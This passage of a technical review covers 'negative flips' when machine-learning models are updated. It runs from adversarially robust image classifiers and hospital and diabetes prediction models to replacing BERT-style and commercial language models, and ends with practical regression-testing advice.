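The old model is robust on two images and the new one on three, but image 1 has become vulnerable. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal it, because both models may classify the unaltered image correctly.

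They measured these flips with seven published CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to resist such alterations. Replacing one network with a more robust one made 2% to 6% of the images newly vulnerable. In one case, the error rate on altered images fell 0.9 points, from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 7.2% of the images became robust and 6.3% stopped being robust.

Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the weights of the more robust network, called the source. Each training step first searches for the alteration of a training image, within the limit, that maximizes the following loss, then changes the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image.

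loss = (1 − α − s) × L + s × D(new, source) + α × r × D(new, old)

L is the ordinary loss and D is half the squared distance between two models' logits. The indicator r is 1 if the old model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. The new model is therefore trained to match the source model on every image, but to match the old model only where r is 1. Angioni and colleagues tried values of α from 0.2 to 0.6 and of s from 0.3 to 0.75, which left only 5% to 10% of the weight for the true labels.

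The table averages their results over ten updates, using 2,000 test images.

| | Error, ordinary images | Negative flips | Error, altered images | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network, unchanged | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Focal distillation | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Focal distillation on altered images | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

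Ordinary focal distillation had the fewest negative flips but more than tripled the robustness negative flips. It trains only on unaltered images, so the network lost much of its resistance to altered ones. A team that checks only the ordinary negative flip rate would choose this method and release a much more vulnerable classifier.

Robustness-congruent training improved accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 points over the unchanged source, less than focal distillation's 4.6, and raised the error on altered images by 0.3 points. It lowered robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points, or about four of the 2,000 images, and these flips increased in three of the ten updates. The method mainly reduces ordinary negative flips without giving up robustness, and does little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

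Angioni and colleagues also prove that limiting flips doesn't slow learning in one sense. The gap between the trained model and the best model within the limit still shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. But the best model within the limit may be less accurate than the best model without one. Their experiments covered only images, and they leave malware for future work.

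### Choosing a sequence of hospital models

*Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a retraining method developed with a large hospital system in Connecticut. The hospital system's model predicts whether a patient will die or enter hospice care by discharge. The data covered 168,815 patients from January 2018 to May 2022, with one record per patient per day. The hospital system retrained the model every six months and planned to shorten the interval to three or four months.

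The method doesn't change how any one model trains. It chooses among models that are almost equally good:

1. Divide the accumulated data into periods. For each period, train many candidate models on different random samples of all the data up to that point.
2. Discard candidates that perform worse than the period's best by more than a set tolerance, such as 1%.
3. Measure the distance between every remaining candidate and every candidate for the next period.
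4. Choose one model per period so that the total distance is as small as possible, and deploy the last one.

Suppose the candidates for the first period are A and B, and those for the second are C and D. A and C perform best, but all four are within the tolerance. If the distance from A to C is 5 and the distance from B to D is 1, the method may choose B and D, whereas ordinary retraining would choose A and C. Finding the best sequence is a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve quickly. When new data arrives, the team repeats the procedure and deploys the last model of the new sequence.

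Stability here means that successive models have similar structures, not that they make the same predictions. For logistic regression, the distance between two models is the sum of squared differences between their coefficients. For boosted trees, which the hospital uses, the distance is based on how much each feature's importance differs between the models. This kind of stability suits doctors who want a model's reasons to stay familiar. Bertsimas and colleagues found that models with similar structures often make similar predictions, but they didn't count how many predictions flipped, and a small change in a coefficient can still flip the prediction for a patient near the cut-off.

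Their distance for neural networks is less informative. It compares the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches its input in different directions. A matrix and its negative have the same singular values, so two networks at zero distance can make very different predictions.

The table shows the hospital results at two tolerances. For each tolerance, it gives the reduction in total distance, then the loss in the area under the ROC curve (AUC), both as percentages of the figures for ordinary retraining. A negative loss means that the AUC increased.

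| | 1% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47% / 0.50% | 70% / 0.89% |
| Decision tree | 24% / −0.02% | 30% / 0.20% |
| Boosted trees | 23% / −0.07% | 25% / 0.03% |
| Neural network | 34% / 1.44% | 84% / 15.01% |

The method made the sequence of boosted-tree models more stable with almost no loss in performance. The neural network's loss exceeded the tolerance in both columns, although Bertsimas and colleagues write that the actual loss was always well below it. The tolerance applies to validation data, so it can't guarantee performance on later patients.

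Across hospital records, photographs and news headlines, the reported average was a 2% loss in predictive power for a 30% gain in stability. That average is for a 10% tolerance, and the neural network's 15% loss accounts for much of the 2%. At a 5% tolerance, the average loss was only 0.64% for the same 30% gain.

These gains are between models within one sequence, but doctors see the last model of one sequence replace the last model of another. In a test with boosted trees over ten updates, the distance between those two final models was on average only 12% smaller than with ordinary retraining. The gains also depend on the measure of feature importance. When Bertsimas and colleagues chose hospital models by one measure and checked them with another, SHAP, the average change between successive models fell by just 6%.

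They also prove that if two sequences start from the same model, their last models can't differ by more than the sum of the two sequences' total distances. The proof assumes that going directly from one model to another is never longer than going through a third. The distance used for logistic regression is based on squared differences, which don't satisfy this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. For example, if a coefficient moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2, each step has a squared distance of 1, for a total of 2, but the direct distance is 4.

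### Predicting high blood sugar in children

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to update a model that predicts whether a young person with type 1 diabetes will have a high-risk week. A high-risk week has more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours above 250 milligrams per decilitre. The data came from four collections of glucose-monitor readings, with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 patient-weeks.

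The researchers divided each collection into six batches by date and assigned each participant to only one batch. They used logistic regression, the most stable of four algorithms in early tests, and compared four strategies: never updating, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on a batch-sized random subset of all past data, and retraining on all past data.

Arbitrariness here means how often many models, each trained on a random resample of the same data, disagreed about a patient. Each gap in the table is the difference between two groups, in percentage points, in the share of high-risk weeks the model identifies. Education and income are those of the child's caregivers.

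| | AUC | Gap: sex | Gap: age | Gap: education | Gap: income | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 0.11 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.07–0.08 |

The random subset gave better predictions than the latest batch, although both contained about the same amount of data. A mixture of periods was evidently more useful than recent data alone. Using all the past data didn't improve the AUC further, but it reduced arbitrariness. A team that looked only at the AUC would see no reason to keep the extra data.

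Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. The table only partly supports this, since that strategy had the smallest gap between boys and girls. Never updating the model had the largest gaps by sex and education, so it can also be unfair.

Churn between successive versions was at most 7%. The researchers called a participant's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped between versions:

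| | Unstable predictions |
|---|---|
| Older / younger | 4.2% / 1.3% |
| Female / male | 5.2% / 4.2% |
| Lower / higher income | 5.4% / 3.6% |
| Lower / higher caregiver education | 5.1% / 4.4% |

They conclude that instability affects already vulnerable groups more. Some of these differences are very small. For example, the rates would correspond to about 13 of 250 girls and 11 of 250 boys. The difference by age is clearer. An AUC of 0.65 is modest, so many of the flips may simply replace one unreliable prediction with another.

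As a safeguard, the system can decline to make a prediction for a patient unlike those in its training data and refer the case to a clinician. This generally improved the remaining predictions, and in several datasets it screened out many patients whose predictions had been unstable. But it sometimes widened the gaps between groups, and the system declined more often for children from poorer or less educated households, who then got less help from the model.

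### Whose flips count, and when to accept them

The same malicious file, or a close variant, can return after a malware detector is updated. A team can therefore keep a library of samples that earlier versions caught and test every new version on it. Modified copies deserve the most attention, since signatures already catch exact ones. An update can also cause the detector to block harmless apps it previously allowed, which cuts users off from software they rely on but usually does less damage than an infection.

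Hospitals rarely see exactly the same case twice. An update to a clinical model does harm partly by invalidating what doctors have learned about when to trust it, as new errors did for the players in Bansal and colleagues' game. The most useful measure would count negative flips separately for each kind of patient. Neither clinical study reports this. Bertsimas and colleagues compare the structures of models, and Bilionis and colleagues don't separate new mistakes from corrections.

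The fields also differ in how quickly old knowledge becomes outdated. On TESSERACT, the fine-tuned detector caught 84.9% of malware from past and current periods but only 70.8% from current and future ones. Ghiani and colleagues suggest prioritizing new threats where malware quickly becomes obsolete, and stability where the return of an old threat would be damaging. Bertsimas and colleagues saw no obvious shift in the Connecticut data, so preferring familiar models is safer there.

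Other hospital data does shift over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 paper, simulated ten years of updates to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using records from a Boston hospital. Without updates, the model's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Retraining every three months on the previous two years of data, and accepting every new version, brought the average over the whole period down to 0.075. The paper's method, which learns how strictly to screen updates, gradually moved toward accepting them all. A rule that favoured the old model would have made predictions worse on average, though the average doesn't show how many patients lost a correct prediction.

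## Language models used as classifiers

A hospital or an antivirus company that trains its own classifier decides when and how to update it. A team has less control when its classifier is a language model that chooses among fixed answers, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint" for a customer's message, because another organisation usually trained the underlying model. The biggest updates come when that organisation replaces the model. The team may be able to fine-tune the replacement or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. If the team only sends prompts to a company's servers, it can't retrain anything, so it can't use warm starts or distillation.

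### Replacing one pretrained text model with another

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base, an early pretrained text model, on a collection of language tasks. They then fine-tuned possible replacements on the same data. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy in points, calculated from the published accuracies, followed by the negative flip rate (NFR) over all test inputs, averaged over five runs.

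| New model | Grammar | Paraphrases | Duplicate questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, new random seed | +1.0 / 3.4% | 0.0 / 4.2% | −0.2 / 2.3% | −0.3 / 3.6% |
| BERT-large | +2.6 / 3.2% | +1.7 / 5.9% | +0.4 / 2.8% | +2.3 / 4.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | +2.0 / 4.7% | +3.2 / 4.7% | +0.5 / 2.0% | +3.8 / 2.6% |
| ELECTRA-base | +3.0 / 5.2% | 0.0 / 5.4% | +0.6 / 3.2% | +5.1 / 3.5% |
| ALBERT-base | −6.3 / 10.7% | +0.2 / 6.9% | 0.0 / 3.8% | +1.4 / 5.2% |

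Xie and colleagues conclude that changing a model's pretraining method or design often causes more negative flips than changing only its random seed. RoBERTa is a partial exception, since switching to it caused fewer negative flips than changing BERT's seed on the two largest test sets. Cai and colleagues found that replacing the pretrained model caused more negative flips than adding training data, and that up to three in ten of the new model's errors were negative flips.

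To reduce negative flips, Xie and colleagues applied distillation only to training examples on which the new model was currently making one. Across seven tasks, this lowered the average negative flip rate by 31% when they retrained BERT-base and by 36% when they moved to BERT-large. The 36% average depends heavily on two tasks with only about 300 and 400 test examples. On the other five, the average reduction was 9%.

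### Retraining the adapters

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied larger models that teams adapt to a task with adapters. An adapter trained for the old base model doesn't fit the new one, so the team has to train another. In MUSCLE, a method developed at Apple, the team does this in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary adapter for the task on the new base model.
2. Copy it, and train the copy further as a "compatibility adapter". At each token, check whether the copy predicts the correct next token. If it does, train it toward the output probabilities of the new model with its ordinary adapter. If it doesn't, train it toward those of the old task model.

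Focal distillation gives extra weight to examples the old model got right, whereas MUSCLE copies the old model where the new one is currently wrong. The old model may be wrong there too, but Echterhoff and colleagues accept this because users may have learned to cope with familiar mistakes. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, tested on questions about everyday physics, MUSCLE removed 34% of the negative flips, compared with 26% for copying the old model everywhere and 20% for copying it only where it was right.

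They tested four updates, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Vicuna. The table gives the NFR over all test inputs, first with an ordinary adapter and then with MUSCLE.

| Update | Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | Everyday physics (PIQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | 10.3% → 6.1% | 11.6% → 7.6% | 8.5% → 7.6% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 10.5% → 6.4% | 9.9% → 7.0% | 11.6% → 10.6% |
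| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 2.5% → 2.3% | 7.8% → 7.7% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 3.1% → 3.3% | 6.2% → 6.1% | 5.9% → 4.2% |

The largest reduction in NFR, 41%, came with a rise in accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. If the relative NFR had stayed the same, that rise alone would have lowered the NFR from 10.3% to about 7.8%, so better accuracy explains more than half of the improvement. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models. Extra training may also have helped, and every variant they compared used the old model. MUSCLE had little effect on the multiple-choice tasks when the new model was much better than the old one. In mathematics, where the old model, Phi 1, solved only 3.4% of the problems, MUSCLE lowered the new model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

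MUSCLE also reduced negative flips in conversation summaries. A summary counted as a negative flip if it shared less of its wording with a reference summary than the old model's summary did. By this sensitive measure, the rate fell from 49% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 40% for the update to Phi 2. The method doesn't cover updates that change how the model splits text into tokens, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

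### Commercial models in 2026

All of those models date from 2023 or earlier. Later studies measured negative flips in newer models but didn't test MUSCLE on them.

Language models often generate text partly at random, which makes negative flips harder to count. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If a team asks it the question twice and treats the answers as coming from an old and a new version, the team will see a negative flip (a right answer followed by a wrong one) with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, even though the model hasn't changed.

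In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a change as reliable if it passed a statistical test and moved the chance of a correct answer by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the version labels at random, they almost never found a reliable change.

| Update and test | Change in average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
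|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

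Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to change, so an easier workload would probably show fewer changes. The last row also depends on how strictly one checks the format. The drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 with a checker that ignored small formatting differences. A team whose software rejects such answers could recover most of that loss by making the software more tolerant, without changing the model.

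Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested a true classification task, grading a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. With a prompt that asks directly for a grade, the NFR between successive versions ranged from 2.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash) to 28.0% (GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini). The paper describes these rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they match the published accuracies only if they are shares of all the passages graded.

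Accuracy fell by about 20 points in the GPT update, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. With a second prompt, the model rated how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings. The same update then had an NFR of only 11.5%, and accuracy rose. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash, the second prompt had the higher NFR, 11.5% against 4.8% for the first. Neither prompt is safer in general, so a team should test its own prompt with each new model.

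### Can anything predict which answers will regress?

Sheng and Lu, whose routing experiment was described earlier, looked for warning signs available when the model answers. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All the models were openly available and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, with two test sets for each.

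The paper's negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. For example, Qwen 3 got 365 of the 1,245 multiple-choice questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly wrong, an NFR of 29.3%. Those 365 questions are 12.2% of all 3,000 in the test.

The main test used only questions the old model had answered correctly. A simple logistic regression predicted negative flips from the new model's confidence, and the test then measured whether adding one more signal improved predictions on held-out questions. The score is how often the regression ranks a negative flip as riskier than an answer that stayed correct, and guessing would score 0.5. One of the more useful signals, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one.

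| Test | Confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

On the larger multiple-choice test, confidence alone already worked well, and most other signals added little. The divergence between the two models' answer probabilities scored almost 1, but this result is nearly circular. If the old answer was right, any different answer is a negative flip, so the divergence detects a flip that has already happened.

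Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, and the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk. A program can look fluent and probable but still fail because of one line, so comparing the two model versions over the whole text can add information. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the same signal helps with one update and hurts with another, and HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few to settle the question. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

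Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal values, which commercial services generally don't provide. Users of these services also can't train an extra copy of the model to find fragile predictions.

### Adding the ability to abstain

Teams can also limit negative flips when they change what a model does rather than replacing it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, from November 2026, presents ReFrain, a method that trains a system answering multiple-choice questions about images to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. The system may also start abstaining on questions it used to get right. ReFrain limits these losses, following Xie and colleagues' formulation, and has the system abstain as often as that limit allows.

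ReFrain leaves the answering model unchanged. A small linear classifier uses the model's logits for the first token of its answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". The threshold is the highest value that keeps losses within the limit on a separate set of labelled questions.

| | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost, of 5,626 answerable questions |
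|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |
| Retraining the model to abstain | 87.5% | 140 (and 33 errors corrected) |

The limit strictly holds only on the questions used to set the threshold. With a limit of 1%, the system lost 1.24% on the test set. ReFrain also can't correct any of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions, whereas retraining corrected some.

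### Options for users without the weights

The simplest way to avoid changes in predictions is to keep using the old version, but commercial services allow this only temporarily. OpenAI lets customers use a model after announcing its retirement, then rejects requests from the shutdown date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic at least 60 days for publicly released ones. From public code on GitHub, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of those projects were probably not in active use, since reviewers classed only 40% of a sample of late migrations as repairs to a working product. Retirement also makes fine-tuned versions of the model unusable. A team that runs a downloadable model itself can keep the old version for as long as it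 has suitable hardware.

While both versions are available, a team can route requests between them. If it can't see confidence scores, it can route by subject, using its own test results. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in law, economics and psychology but got worse at physics, so a team could send physics questions to the older model. Lai and colleagues' idea of storing the old model's outputs also works here, since they remain available after the shutdown.

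Teams can test a model on a fixed set of cases without access to its internals. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the set cover core tasks and past failures, and that teams rerun it whenever the provider, model version or prompt changes. Few teams seem to do this. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of the messages describing a migration mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

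The test set should check format as well as content. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login code stayed stable, while output for tasks requiring structured data often changed. One version wrapped its output in extra fields, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change at the provider may be the cause, though ordinary randomness could have the same effect.

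Running each case once is not enough when a model's answers vary between runs. Across all of Xu and Wu's comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, single runs showed a negative flip on only 87 of the 202 questions that had become reliably worse. They also showed 88 negative flips on questions that had not. Fifty runs per question may be too expensive, but Cacioli estimates that three can give fairly consistent scores. Human grading adds to the expense. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by using a limited number of human judgments to calibrate automatic scores. The team has to record the old model's answers before the shutdown, because it can't count negative flips without them.
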